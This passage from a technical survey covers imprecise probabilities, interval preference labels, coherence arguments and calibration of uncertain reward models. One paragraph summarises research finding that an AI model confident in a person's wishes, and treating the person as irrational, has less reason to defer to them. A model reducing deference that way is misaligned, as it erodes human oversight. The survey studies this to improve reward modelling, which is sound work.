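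Wang and Chau tested the classifier with three kinds of labels: human judgments (about 50 per image in the main dataset, CIFAR-10H), the predictions of another network, the "teacher", and single labels softened by moving 5 to 20% of the probability to other classes. The table compares the two-headed classifier with an ensemble of five networks trained on the same label information. Calibration error is the average distance between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. The last column averages accuracy as the classifier rejects more and more of the images with the least certain predictions.

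| Labels | Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments (CIFAR-10H) | Two heads | 87.0% | 2.9% | 97.1% |
| | Ensemble | 87.0% | 4.3% | 96.9% |
| Teacher's predictions (CIFAR-100) | Two heads | 77.2% | 10.6% | 90.6% |
| | Ensemble | 72.7% | 29.9% | 86.5% |
| 5% softening (CIFAR-100) | Two heads | 79.3% | 2.7% | 93.4% |
| | Ensemble | 80.3% | 9.1% | 93.8% |

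The two-headed classifier takes much less compute to run than five networks, so matching them is a good result. With human labels, the differences are small, and two other methods had lower calibration errors, of about 1%, but were somewhat less accurate. Wang and Chau's method ranks first on their overall score for all three human-labelled datasets, but that score rescales each measure so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0, which makes small differences look large.

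The advantage is greatest with the teacher's predictions, but Wang and Chau had deliberately softened those labels, and a network trained directly on soft labels learns to be underconfident. The optimistic head partly undoes the softening, which probably explains much of the improvement in calibration. The method still had the best overall score without the softening.

All of these tests use image classification, where annotators name a class instead of comparing two responses, and none lets them answer "undecided". Wang and Chau also prove a limit on the error of the averaged prediction. The proof assumes that each label's credal set contains the true probabilities, and the limit becomes looser as the sets widen. The proof does not cover the calibration of the predicted bounds.

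### Ranges of strength for each response

Interval labels apply to pairs of responses, while a reward model scores each response separately. The obvious way to connect them is to give each response a range of rewards. *Inferring from an imprecise Plackett–Luce model* (Adam, Van Camp and colleagues, 2020) does this for rankings of several items.

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer rankings and gives every item a positive strength. An item's probability of coming first is its share of the total strength. Once the first item is removed, each remaining item's probability of coming second is its share of the remaining strength, and so on. Adam and colleagues allow a set of possible strengths instead of one value per item. One item then ranks above another for certain if its lowest possible strength exceeds the other's highest.

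In their example, four items have strengths of 0.375 to 0.625, exactly 0.083, 0.033 to 0.2, and 0.125 to 0.375, and the strengths must add up to 1. Of the 24 possible rankings, only four are the most probable for some allowed choice of strengths. In all four, the first item ranks above the second and third, and the fourth ranks above the second. The order of the second and third items varies.

Adam and colleagues get a set of strengths from data by keeping all values that explain the data nearly as well as the best one. If "nearly as well" means at least 15% of the maximum likelihood, the 70 decided votes in the running example would give every preference probability from about 0.53 to 0.75. This range reflects only the sample size, so it would shrink to 0.643 with enough votes, while the range that comes from the undecided answers would not shrink.

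Adam and colleagues tested the model on datasets in which each case comes with a ranking of 6 to 16 labels. They compared it with a simpler method that uses one precise probability per pair and declines to rank two labels if the probability is too close to one half. *Label Ranking with Abstention* (2011) had proved that this simpler method always yields a consistent partial ranking under the Plackett-Luce and Mallows ranking models, as long as the cut-off is at least one half. Both methods made fewer mistakes when they could leave pairs unranked, and they performed about equally well, even after the researchers removed 60% of the label pairs or swapped neighbouring labels.

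A developer does not need sets of probabilities just to let a model abstain, because a precise model with a cut-off abstains equally well in these tests. However, the precise model treats a pair as undecided only because the predicted probability is close to one half.

Ranges for individual responses have a further limit, which the small-improvement test exposes. Suppose that A+ is clearly better than A and B+ clearly better than B, so in both cases the improved version's range lies entirely above the original's. If A+ is not clearly better than B, the bottom of A+'s range is no higher than the top of B's. The top of A's range must then be below the bottom of B+'s:

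$$\overline r_A<\underline r_{A^+}\le\overline r_B<\underline r_{B^+}.$$

B+ is therefore clearly better than A. At least one of the two improvements always ends the indecision, however wide the ranges are and however much they differ between responses. *A pairwise label ranking method with imprecise scores and partial predictions* has the same property, because it combines its scores into *interval orders*, which are rankings made by comparing ranges in this way. Separate ranges therefore cannot represent an annotator who stays undecided after each improvement.

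### Sets of reward functions

Modelling such an annotator requires a set of reward functions, each of which scores every response. One response is better than another only if all the functions agree that it is. The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok developed this kind of representation in 2004 for preferences that obey the usual axioms of utility theory except completeness, the requirement that a person can rank any two options.

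The annotator from the earlier examples was torn between response A, which was safer by 0.6, and B, which was more useful by 0.8. Under Flanigan and Si's model, safety then counts between 0.8 and 2.2 times as much as usefulness. If usefulness has a weight of 1, A's reward minus B's ranges from 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.32 to 0.6 × 2.2 − 0.8 = 0.52.

If A is made more useful by 0.1, every reward function in the set scores the improved version, A+, exactly 0.1 above A. But the gap between A+ and B runs from −0.22 to 0.62, so the functions still differ on which of those two is better. They also differ if B is improved by 0.1 instead, because the gap between A and B+ runs from −0.42 to 0.42. The set can represent indecision that survives both small improvements because A and A+ share the same uncertainty, which cancels when they are compared. The Rao-Kupper model implicitly lets the rewards of A and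 A+ vary independently, so their uncertainty does not cancel.

Bradley-Terry turns every reward gap into a probability, so a set of reward functions also gives an interval label for each pair, here [0.42, 0.63] for A against B. The set contains more information than the separate labels do. Suppose a third response, C, is exactly as safe and as useful as A, so every function gives A and C the same reward. From only the intervals for A against B and B against C, one would have to add the corresponding ranges of reward gaps and could conclude only that the gap between A and C lies between −0.84 and 0.84.

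In Flanigan and Si's simulation, each person has one true weight for safety, and the range from 0.8 to 2.2 shows how far a single answer narrows it down. The range means something different in Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's representation, which applies Levi's distinction to values by allowing a person to have no single weight.

Sets of reward functions and sets of probabilities also represent different kinds of indecision. A set of probabilities represents the indecision of an annotator who does not know the right dose of a painkiller, and it shrinks to a single probability when somebody looks up the dose. If the annotator is instead torn between safety and usefulness, the model needs a set of reward functions, which more facts may not narrow. A developer who records both cases as the interval [0.45, 0.75] cannot tell which one more information would resolve.

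*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model could learn from such conflicts. Annotators can answer that the first option is better, that the second is better, that the two are equivalent, or that they are incomparable. The model gives each option a separate reward for each of d objectives, such as safety and usefulness. Different weightings of the objectives produce a set of reward functions, which all agree when one option is better on every objective.

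Each answer gets a score, which becomes a probability in the same way as in McElfresh and colleagues' models of indecision. Write δ for the list of reward gaps, one per objective. The scores are

$$S_A=\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i,\qquad S_B=-\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i,\qquad S_{\text{equal}}=a,\qquad S_{\text{incomparable}}=\gamma\sqrt d\,\operatorname{sd}(\delta)+b,$$

where sd is the standard deviation of the gaps. The constants a and b set how readily annotators give the last two answers, and γ sets how strongly conflict affects them. If A is slightly better on everything, the gaps are similar and their standard deviation is small. If A is much safer and much less useful, the standard deviation is large and "incomparable" becomes likely.

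Suppose that a is 0.5, b is −1 and γ is 1, and that A is ahead of B by 3 on safety and behind by 2.5 on usefulness. The model predicts that 83% of annotators will call A and B incomparable. If A+ improves on A by 2 on both objectives, the model predicts that 77% of annotators will prefer A+ to A, but that 62% will still call A+ and B incomparable. Tie models with one reward per response cannot make both of these predictions. With a single objective and no "incomparable" answer, the model reduces to Davidson's, and if the "equal" answer is also removed, it reduces to Bradley-Terry.

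Representing conflict makes training harder. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the reward gap, so it has no false minimum where training could get stuck. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with two or more objectives can have a convex loss for all four answers and still behave sensibly in extreme cases. The loss for "incomparable" should be low when A is far ahead on safety and far behind on usefulness, or when the positions are reversed. It should be higher in between, where the responses are equal, but a convex function cannot rise between two low points. When training gets stuck, the remaining error may grow with the share of incomparable answers, and collecting more data does not remove it.

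The objectives are also hard to recover. Under ideal conditions, comparisons determine the sum of an option's rewards. With two objectives, they also determine the individual rewards, but not which objective is which or how large the conflict between them is. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives predict the same answers. Drago and colleagues assume that the developer knows how many objectives there are, and that annotators say "incomparable" because the objectives conflict, not because they lack information.

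Their only illustration is a small grid world, so it is unknown how well the model would work for chatbot responses. Even if it worked well, a developer with three objectives could not tell from the comparisons alone which learned reward represented safety. Annotators would have to judge safety separately to make that clear.

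## Coherence arguments for and against sets of probabilities

Sets of probabilities escape Lindley's argument, but they need standards of their own, and it is an open question whether people who use them will make foolish decisions. Most of the arguments on both sides involve bets and concern ideal agents, who act on their probabilities and have unlimited time to think, whereas a reward model trained on interval labels may only record what annotators said.

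### Sure loss and coherence

Walley interprets lower and upper probabilities as buying and selling prices for tickets that pay a dollar if an event happens. The prices *avoid sure loss* if no combination of acceptable purchases and sales is certain to lose money. They are *coherent* if they avoid sure loss and no combination of acceptable bets amounts to buying a ticket for more than its stated buying price or selling it for less than its stated selling price.

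*Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) gives the example of someone who will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if an event happens, and 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.30 together and exactly one pays out, so the buyer loses 30 cents either way. Prices avoid sure loss if at least one probability distribution fits within all the bounds they imply. They are coherent if those bounds are exactly the lowest and highest values in some credal set.

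Suppose exactly one of three responses is best, and someone gives each the same range of probabilities. The table uses ranges from Seidenfeld and colleagues.

| Range for each response | Avoids sure loss | Coherent | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.80 | No | No | Three tickets cost $1.65 and pay $1 |
| 0.20 to 0.45 | Yes | Yes | Some credal set has exactly these bounds |
| 0.10 to 0.35 | Yes | No | If two responses have at most 0.35 each, the other has at least 0.30 |
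| 0.05 to 0.30 | No | No | Selling three tickets brings in 90 cents and costs $1 |

With the range from 0.10 to 0.35, selling tickets on two of the responses for 35 cents each has the same effect as buying a ticket on the remaining one for 30 cents. The person has therefore agreed to pay 30 cents for that ticket, even though they stated 10. Nobody can exploit this inconsistency, but the range is wider than it needs to be.

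### A cycle of three responses

Pairwise comparisons can lead to a sure loss even when each one looks reasonable. Suppose that "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" each have a lower probability of 0.7. Someone with these bounds would pay 70 cents for a $1 ticket on each, or $2.10 in all. But no ranking makes all three statements true, so the tickets pay at most $2 and the buyer loses at least 10 cents.

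Precise probabilities can fail in the same way. A network that takes two responses as input and outputs a probability for the pair could give 0.7 for all three comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model avoids this because its reward gaps around a cycle sum to zero. Rao-Kupper intervals also avoid sure loss, since each contains the Bradley-Terry probability for the same rewards.

To check the interval labels for three responses, a developer adds up the bounds around the cycle. The labels avoid sure loss exactly when

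$$\underline p_{AB}+\underline p_{BC}+\underline p_{CA}\le 2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \overline p_{AB}+\overline p_{BC}+\overline p_{CA}\ge 1.$$

The condition on the upper bounds covers the cycle in the opposite direction. For coherence, each bound must also be attainable given the other two labels. Suppose the labels are [0.45, 0.75] for A against B, as in the running example, [0.70, 0.90] for B against C and [0.60, 0.80] for C against A. The lower bounds add up to 1.75, so there is no sure loss. But the probability that A beats B cannot exceed 2 − 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.70, so the developer can lower that label's upper bound from 0.75 to 0.70.

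With more responses, the developer needs a linear program to check whether some weighting of the possible rankings satisfies every label. Ten responses have 3.6 million rankings, so it makes sense to check triples first. A triple that fails proves a sure loss, but a dataset can pass on every triple and still fail as a whole. Most preference datasets contain few triples to check, because they compare each response with only one other.

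Labels can fail this check and still record the votes accurately. Suppose that a different group of 100 people judged each pair, and that 70 people in each group picked the first response. All three figures are correct, and each of the 300 people could have been consistent. Someone who bought a ticket on the next vote for each pair would not face a sure loss either, because all three tickets could pay out. If the same 100 people had judged all three pairs, at least ten of them must have given circular preferences. The failure shows only that no distribution over rankings fits the votes. A Bradley-Terry model trained on these votes would give all three responses the same reward.

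### Must a rational person rank everything?

Neither of Walley's conditions requires the lower and upper probabilities to be equal, so both allow a gap between buying and selling prices. Preferences can have the same kind of gap, which violates the completeness axiom of utility theory.

In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, even as a standard for rational choice. He showed that without completeness, a utility function can still agree with every preference a person has, but a higher utility no longer implies a preference. In the 1990s, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane developed a theory that represents a person with incomplete preferences by a set of probability-utility pairs. The person prefers one option to another only if it ranks higher under every pair in the set. The theory covers both an annotator who doesn't know the right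 dose of a painkiller and one who is torn between safety and usefulness.

The case against completeness is that it requires a person's preferences to exist, whereas an axiom such as transitivity constrains how they fit together. An annotator who has no ranking of two responses has not contradicted anything.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, add a practical argument. They model an AI assistant that learns what a person wants from the person's choices, then either acts or defers to them. Someone forced to choose between incomparable options may pick at random and later reverse the choice, and the reversal looks like a mistake to the assistant. Earlier work on the model found that an assistant has less reason to defer if it is very sure what the person wants and treats the person as irrational.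 Forced choices can therefore make people look less worth deferring to than they are. This argument applies to a model that only records preferences, because the error is already in the data.

### The money pump

Opponents of incomplete preferences reply that people who have them can trade their way to a worse outcome. Suppose someone has response A and cannot rank it against response B. A−, a version of A with a misspelt name, is worse than A, but the person cannot rank A− against B either. They may therefore swap A for B and then B for A−, which leaves them with a worse version of what they started with. Further swaps to ever worse versions of B and A could continue the decline indefinitely.

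The pump works only on someone with the kind of indecision that the small-improvement test detects. Someone who finds A and B equally good prefers B to A− and so refuses the last swap. The pump is also weaker than the one against someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because that person wants to make every swap, while someone with incomplete preferences is merely free to make them.

The usual reply is that the person can refuse any option worse than one they have already turned down. After giving up A for B, they refuse A− and keep B. This rule prevents the loss while leaving their preferences incomplete.

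Critics object that the rule makes rational choice depend on the past. Suppose two people hold B and have the same preferences, but only one of them used to have A. The one who had A must refuse A−, while the other may accept it. This is a mistake if a choice should depend only on what someone can still get. Defenders answer that the past matters because it determines the overall result of a series of choices.

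Another objection is that someone who follows the rule for long enough behaves like a person with complete preferences, so the gaps no longer matter. But until the person chooses, their preferences don't settle the choice, and another person with the same gaps could end up with a different ranking. The more serious problem for software is that the rule requires memory, which a system that treats every choice as new does not have.

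For the annotator who was torn between a safer response A and a more useful response B, A's reward minus B's ranged from −0.32 to 0.52 across the set of reward functions. If A− is a version of A that is worse by 0.1, its reward minus B's ranges from −0.42 to 0.42. Some functions therefore rank B above A, and others rank A− above B. No function does both, because every function ranks A above A−. An agent that picked one function and kept to it would never swap A for B and then B for A−, even without remembering its choices, but its preferences would then be complete.

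The money-pump argument applies to any system that uses reports of "no ranking" to make a series of choices. It doesn't apply to a reward model that only produces those reports, because the model makes no trades.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, makes a similar argument against ranges of probability. An agent receives two offers about some statement H, one right after the other. A 2026 summary of the same name gives the payoffs.

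| | If H is true | If H is false | Worth accepting alone if H's probability is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet against H | Lose $10 | Win $15 | Below 0.6 |
| Bet on H | Win $15 | Lose $10 | Above 0.4 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 | Anything |

The agent knows both offers in advance and learns nothing between them. An agent with a precise probability always accepts at least one bet, because every probability is below 0.6 or above 0.4. But suppose the agent's probabilities range from 0.333 to 1, as the imprecise Dirichlet model gives after a single vote for A. Each bet has an expected loss at one end of that range, so the agent may refuse both and miss a certain gain of $5. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational agent has precise probabilities.

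The problem does not arise with these bets for the running example's range, from 0.45 to 0.75, because the bet on H is favourable throughout. It does arise with different stakes. If the bet against H loses $7 when H is true and wins $13 when H is false, and the bet on H wins $9 when H is true and loses $11 when H is false, accepting both guarantees $2. But each bet alone has an expected loss of $2 at one end of the range.

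One answer is that the agent can plan before the first offer, see that refusing both bets is worse than accepting both, and rule that plan out. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that agents with ranges can make reasonable sequences of choices and that Elga's assumptions are too strong. A critic can reply that an agent who has refused the bet against H faces the same offer as someone who has only heard of the bet on H, and that person may refuse. This is the same dispute as the one about the money pump, and the same rule resolves it. The agent should accept the bet on H because refusing would leave it with less than it has already passed up.

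Another answer is that the result depends on how the agent uses its range of probabilities. Suppose it thinks ahead and judges each option by the lowest expected value across that range. If it takes the bet against H, it will also take the bet on H, because that turns a gamble into a certain $5. If it refuses the bet against H, it will refuse the other too and end up with nothing. It therefore accepts both. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler argues that Elga has not shown that only precise probabilities satisfy the principle behind the argument. Chandler also finds that a slightly weaker principle is compatible with at least one way of using ranges, but not all.

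Elga's bets therefore show that an agent that uses probability ranges needs foresight or a suitable decision rule, which is less than Elga claims. They don't show that a developer should replace the label [0.45, 0.75] with a single number, because a label doesn't accept or refuse bets.

### When learning widens a range

New evidence usually narrows a range, but it can also widen one. Lyon (2017), in *Vague Credence*, imagines an urn of 100 balls, of which between 0 and 70 are blue. A trustworthy friend says that 30 to 60 are blue, but an even more trustworthy friend then says that the first was lying, so the range returns to 0 to 70. This is sensible because the later evidence cancels the earlier evidence.

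*Dilation* is stranger because the range widens whatever one learns. Wheeler, in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, counts work on dilation with Larry Wasserman among Seidenfeld's most striking contributions. For a small example, suppose that a fair coin decides whether response A appears on the left of the screen. The probability that it does is exactly 0.5. An annotator prefers A with some probability p between 0.45 and 0.75, whichever side it is on. The developer learns that the annotator clicked the response on the left, but not which response that was. The probability that A was on the left is now

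$$\frac{0.5\,p}{0.5\,p+0.5\,(1-p)}=p,$$

which can be anything from 0.45 to 0.75. If the annotator had clicked on the right, it would be 1 − p, or anything from 0.25 to 0.55. The developer can tell in advance that an exact probability will turn into a range 0.30 wide.

This makes sense because a click on the left suggests that A was on the left if the annotator probably prefers A, and that it was not if the annotator probably prefers B. The developer does not know which preference is more likely, and so cannot tell whether the click is evidence for or against A having been on the left.

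But dilation can make an agent avoid free information. Suppose an agent judges options by their lowest expected value, and can buy a ticket for 48 cents that pays a dollar if A was on the left. Before the click, the ticket is worth 50 cents, so the agent expects to gain 2 cents. Afterwards, it could be worth as little as 45 cents or 25 cents, so the agent would refuse it. The agent would therefore pay up to 2 cents not to hear about the click. An agent that maximises expected winnings with a precise probability would never pay to avoid free information.

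A model that only records judgments is not used to decide whether to gather more information, but dilation still affects how a developer should read its output. More votes on the same pair can narrow a range of probabilities, but evidence that links a known quantity to an unknown one can widen it, so the width of the range does not measure how much data went into it.

### Why ordinary scoring fails for ranges

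Developers may want to pay annotators for honest probabilities. This is easy for single numbers, because under a *strictly proper* scoring rule, such as squared error, people minimize their expected penalty only by stating what they believe. For example, under squared error, someone who thinks A has a 60% chance of winning expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 0.6, and 0.25 for saying 0.5 or 0.7.

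Seidenfeld and colleagues try to extend the squared error to ranges by using whichever end is more favourable, the upper end if the event happens and the lower end if it does not. The range from 0 to 1 then never receives a penalty, so everyone would state it. Adding the width of the range to the penalty instead discourages people from stating ranges they honestly hold. Someone who honestly states 0.25 to 0.75 gets a penalty of 0.5625 whatever happens, while someone who states 0.5 gets 0.25.

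They prove that no other continuous formula makes the true range strictly best either. For questions with two possible answers, a proof in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield, 2017) shows why. Suppose a rule gives the range from 0.45 to 0.75 a penalty of 0.16 if A wins. The penalties for single numbers vary continuously from best to worst, so some number gets the same penalty if A wins. If the penalty is the squared error, this number is 0.60, and its penalty is 0.36 if B wins.

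If the penalty for stating the range when B wins is more than 0.36, stating 0.60 is never worse than stating the range and is sometimes better. If the penalty is less than 0.36, annotators who believe 0.60 should state the range instead. The scoring rule avoids both faults only if the penalty is exactly 0.36, and then annotators score the same whether they state the range or 0.60.

In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler examine which of the assumptions could be relaxed. Allowing infinite penalties does not help, and allowing discontinuous penalties helps only if the penalty is discontinuous almost everywhere. They drop the requirement that an honest report be the only best one. Under some further plausible conditions, every acceptable rule then scores a range as if it were one of the numbers in it. For example, a rule that uses the midpoint gives the same penalty to 0.5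 and to the range from 0 to 1.

Philosophers disagree about what this means for ideal agents. Schoenfield considers a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. Some philosophers say that rationality requires a range of probabilities in this case, but Schoenfield shows that the pursuit of accuracy cannot be the reason. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler accept this, but think the reason was always the quality of the evidence, which is better for someone who has tossed a coin many times than for someone who has never seen it.

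According to *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*, only some combinations of accuracy measure and decision rule recommend ranges of probabilities. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, point out that standard accuracy-based approaches let people switch between a precise probability and a range without new evidence. On their alternative, it is always irrational to widen a precise probability into a range arbitrarily, but it can be rational to narrow a range that way.

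A reward model with two outputs can still learn the bounds in the running example, because each bound is an ordinary probability of something the developer can observe. The impossibility result applies when the range describes only someone's beliefs and a single outcome has to determine the penalty.

### Paying annotators who state ranges

Paying annotators for calibration alone would be a mistake, because an annotator who always states a range of 0 to 1 would always be calibrated. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines ranges as calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones.

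Betting prices have a similar weakness. In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025) consider someone who must name a buying and a selling price to an opponent who already knows the answer. The only safe prices are 0 for buying and 1 for selling.

The known ways around the impossibility result all rely on assumptions about how annotators think. Seidenfeld and colleagues score the two ends of a probability interval separately. For a stated lower end x, the penalty is (1 − x)² if the event happens and 1 + x² if it does not. For a stated upper end y, the penalty is 1 + (1 − y)² if the event happens and y² if it does not. An annotator who judges each report by its worst expected penalty does best by stating each end honestly.

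But this no longer works if the two penalties are added together. An annotator who knows nothing and honestly states 0 to 1 gets a total penalty of 2, compared with 1.5 for stating 0.5. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore use one penalty only to break ties in the other, which is hard to do with money because a payment is a single amount. A developer could instead ask one group of annotators for lower ends and another for upper ends, and pay each group by its own formula.

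Schervish and colleagues keep the ordinary scoring rule but ask a person for every number they would be willing to submit. Someone who accepts any number that is best according to at least one probability in their set will list the whole set. Someone who minimises the worst expected penalty will list only one number. With squared errors, that number is 0.5 if their range contains it, and otherwise the end of the range nearest to 0.5. Worst-case training on an interval label stops at the same number. The scoring rule also gives people little reason to make the list complete, since only one number can be scored.

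In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) have the payer announce that a random draw will pick a single probability from the annotator's reported range. If the range is 0.45 to 0.75 and the draw lands a third of the way up, the payer acts on 0.55 and shares the resulting gain or loss with the annotator. The draw could land anywhere in the range, so both ends affect what the annotator can expect to earn, and honesty is strictly best. The proof assumes that annotators use the same draw to settle their own indecision. Annotators who don't will still have no clear reason to be honest. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work.

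A simpler approach is to pay a flat fee for the range, also ask for a best guess, and base any bonus on the guess alone. An experiment by Lyon suggests that ranges are informative even without a bonus. In it, 350 people, each paid a dollar, gave a lower probability, an upper probability and a best guess for 30 questions about future events, from politics to the Academy Awards. Lyon then averaged the best guesses, weighting each by 1 minus the width of the person's range, so a guess with a range from 0.45 to 0.75 had a weight of 0.70.

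The weighted average had a squared error 7.6% lower than the plain average, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.2% to 11.1%. Using the midpoints of the ranges instead of the best guesses reduced the error by only 4.8%, so asking for both was useful. However, later events settled all of Lyon's questions, and they do not settle a choice between a safer response and a more useful one. In such a choice, a wide range may reflect a real conflict, and giving it less weight would discard some of the indecision the developer wanted to record.

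### Endpoints that are too sharp

A range of probabilities such as 0.45 to 0.75 has two exact endpoints, even though people turn to ranges partly because a single number such as 0.643 seems too exact. Lyon illustrates the problem with an urn of 100 balls, "about 30" of them black and the rest blue or red. The range for the probability of drawing blue should not be exactly 0 to 0.7, because "about 30" sets no exact limit, and any other endpoints would be just as arbitrary. Much of what people learn from each other is vague in this way.

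One response is to blur the ends by using a fuzzy set, to which probabilities belong by degree. Lyon draws a membership curve for the chance of rain that peaks near 0.8, but admits that the evidence could not distinguish it from a slightly different curve. The philosopher Susanna Rinard makes the same complaint about the edge of a fuzzy set, since there is no good way to say which probability is the lowest that belongs to it to any degree.

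Lyon concludes that numbers, ranges and fuzzy sets are all imperfect models of a vague state of mind. A single number summarises roughly where someone's opinion lies, and a range summarises how spread out it is. Lyon quotes the philosopher David Christensen, who points out that a lake has no exact northern or southern edge, but two latitudes still describe its position much better than one.

This is a convincing defence of annotators' stated ranges, provided that developers don't rely too heavily on the exact endpoints. They would be taking the numbers too literally if they treated a range starting at 0.49 as undecided and one starting at 0.51 as a clear preference for A.

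The objection does not apply to the label [0.45, 0.75] in the running example, because its ends come from vote counts. It does apply when a developer uses the imprecise Dirichlet model to allow for a small sample, since someone has to choose the number of imaginary votes. With 100 judgments, choosing one imaginary vote instead of two raises the lower bound only from 0.441 to 0.446. After a single vote for A, the same choice raises it from 0.333 to 0.5.

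## Checking whether stated reward uncertainty is right

A reward model can output bounds of 0.45 and 0.75 on the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another, whether or not the evidence supports them. A developer who wants to act on the bounds, for instance by penalising uncertain rewards, first has to compare them with judgments not used in training. The method for doing this is standard for single probabilities, but tests for bounds are newer, and most leave out undecided answers.

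### Calibration error for probabilities and bounds

A reward model's probabilities are well calibrated if annotators prefer A in 60% of the pairs where the model gives A a probability of 0.6, and likewise for every other value. Few predictions are exactly 0.6, so researchers sort them into bins and compare averages. The *expected calibration error* is

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|f_m-\bar p_m\bigr|,$$

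where bin m holds n_m of the n predictions, p̄_m is their average, and f_m is how often annotators preferred A. Suppose a model gives A an average of 0.6 in 600 pairs, of which A wins 324, or 54%. In another 400 pairs it gives A an average of 0.9, and A wins 320, or 80%. The error is 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.076.

Which response counts as "A" is arbitrary, so *RewardUQ* enters every test pair twice, once in each order. Each pair then contributes one win and one loss, so a model that outputs 0.5 for every pair has a calibration error of exactly zero. Calibration error is therefore informative only alongside accuracy.

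For bounds, *RewardUQ* counts errors in one direction. A lower bound is wrong if it is higher than the observed frequency, and an upper bound is wrong if it is lower. The error for lower bounds is

$$\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\max\bigl(\bar{\underline p}_m-f_m,\,0\bigr),$$

with the bins now sorted by lower bound. If the lower bounds in a bin average 0.45 and A wins 50% of the time, the error is zero. If A wins 40% of the time, it is 0.05. Upper bounds have the same error as lower bounds, because swapping the two responses turns one into the other.

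A model that gives bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair passes this test perfectly, as does an annotator who always states that range. Anyone who reports an error for bounds should therefore also report the bounds' average width.

Averaging within a bin can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the model gives a lower bound of 0.45 for two pairs in the same bin, and the true shares of people who prefer A are 0.3 and 0.7. The bound is too high for the first pair, but the average share is 0.5, so the bin shows no error. With one judgment per pair, nobody could tell this case from one where both shares are 0.5.

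### Four methods on one benchmark

*RewardUQ* compares four common ways to estimate a reward model's epistemic uncertainty. Each produces a reward r and an uncertainty u for every response. The reward interval runs from r − βu to r + βu, where β is a constant the researchers choose.

- The first method adds 20 small networks to a frozen language model. Each network outputs a reward, r is the average and u is the standard deviation.
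- The second trains eight LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify the language model's layers. It calculates r and u in the same way.
- The third trains one language model with DPO and runs it 20 times, each time switching off a random part of its final internal representation. The implicit rewards vary from run to run.
- The fourth puts a single linear layer on a frozen language model and estimates a probability distribution over the layer's weights. The spread of that distribution gives u directly.

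The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 preference pairs, then trained on datasets of 77,000 and 273,000 pairs as well. They started from either Qwen3, a family of general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or Skywork-Reward-V2, versions of Qwen3 already trained on 26 million preference pairs. The final test was RewardBench, a public benchmark in which every prompt has one preferred and one rejected response.

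Besides calibration, they measured how often a model was *confident*, meaning that the reward intervals of the two responses did not overlap. Their ranking score rises with the share of predictions that are confident and right, and falls with the share that are confident and wrong. Suppose 80% of a model's predictions are right, with 40% of all predictions confident and right and 4% confident and wrong. With the weights the researchers chose, the score is

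$$\frac{0.40}{0.8+0.2\times0.2}-\frac{0.04}{0.2+0.2\times0.8}=0.37.$$

A model that always gave bounds of 0 and 1 would score zero, because it would never be confident. The score therefore discourages overly wide bounds, but it does not measure how wide they are.

The Bayesian linear layer scored best in most settings but scored worse than the 20 small networks after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model affected the score more than the method did, especially for the two methods that leave the language model frozen, which did much better when they started from Skywork. Each increase in model size improved the score less, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

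The methods look well calibrated. For Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, all four methods had calibration errors below 0.1 for predictions and below 0.01 for bounds. Across the wider experiments, the error for bounds typically stayed below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the 20 small networks on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3.

The small error for bounds is weaker evidence than it seems. When tuning each method, the researchers discarded settings whose error for bounds exceeded 0.01 on UltraFeedback, so they had already selected for this result. The constant β also differs between methods (2 for the small networks and 0.5 for the Bayesian layer), and a larger β makes any bounds safer.

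RewardBench also contains only decided pairs, so a model that states wide bounds where people cannot choose scores no higher for it. The results show how well the bounds fit decided pairs, but not whether they would widen for the 30 undecided annotators in the running example.

### The offset problem

The bounds in *RewardUQ* have another weakness, which comes from giving each response its own interval. The upper bound on the probability of preferring A combines the top of A's interval with the bottom of B's, and the lower bound does the reverse:

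$$\overline p=\sigma(\overline r_A-\underline r_B),\qquad \underline p=\sigma(\underline r_A-\overline r_B).$$

Suppose an ensemble has two reward models, and take the lowest and highest reward as the ends of each interval.

| | First model | Second model | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of A | 1 | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Reward of B | 0 | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Reward gap, calculated within each model | 1 | 1 | Exactly 1 |
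| Reward gap, built from the separate ranges | | | −1 to 3 |

Both models give A the same probability, 0.73, but the separate ranges produce bounds of 0.27 and 0.95. With two standard deviations on either side of the average, as in *RewardUQ*, the bounds would be 0.01 and 0.999. All of this apparent uncertainty comes from the second model adding 2 to every reward.

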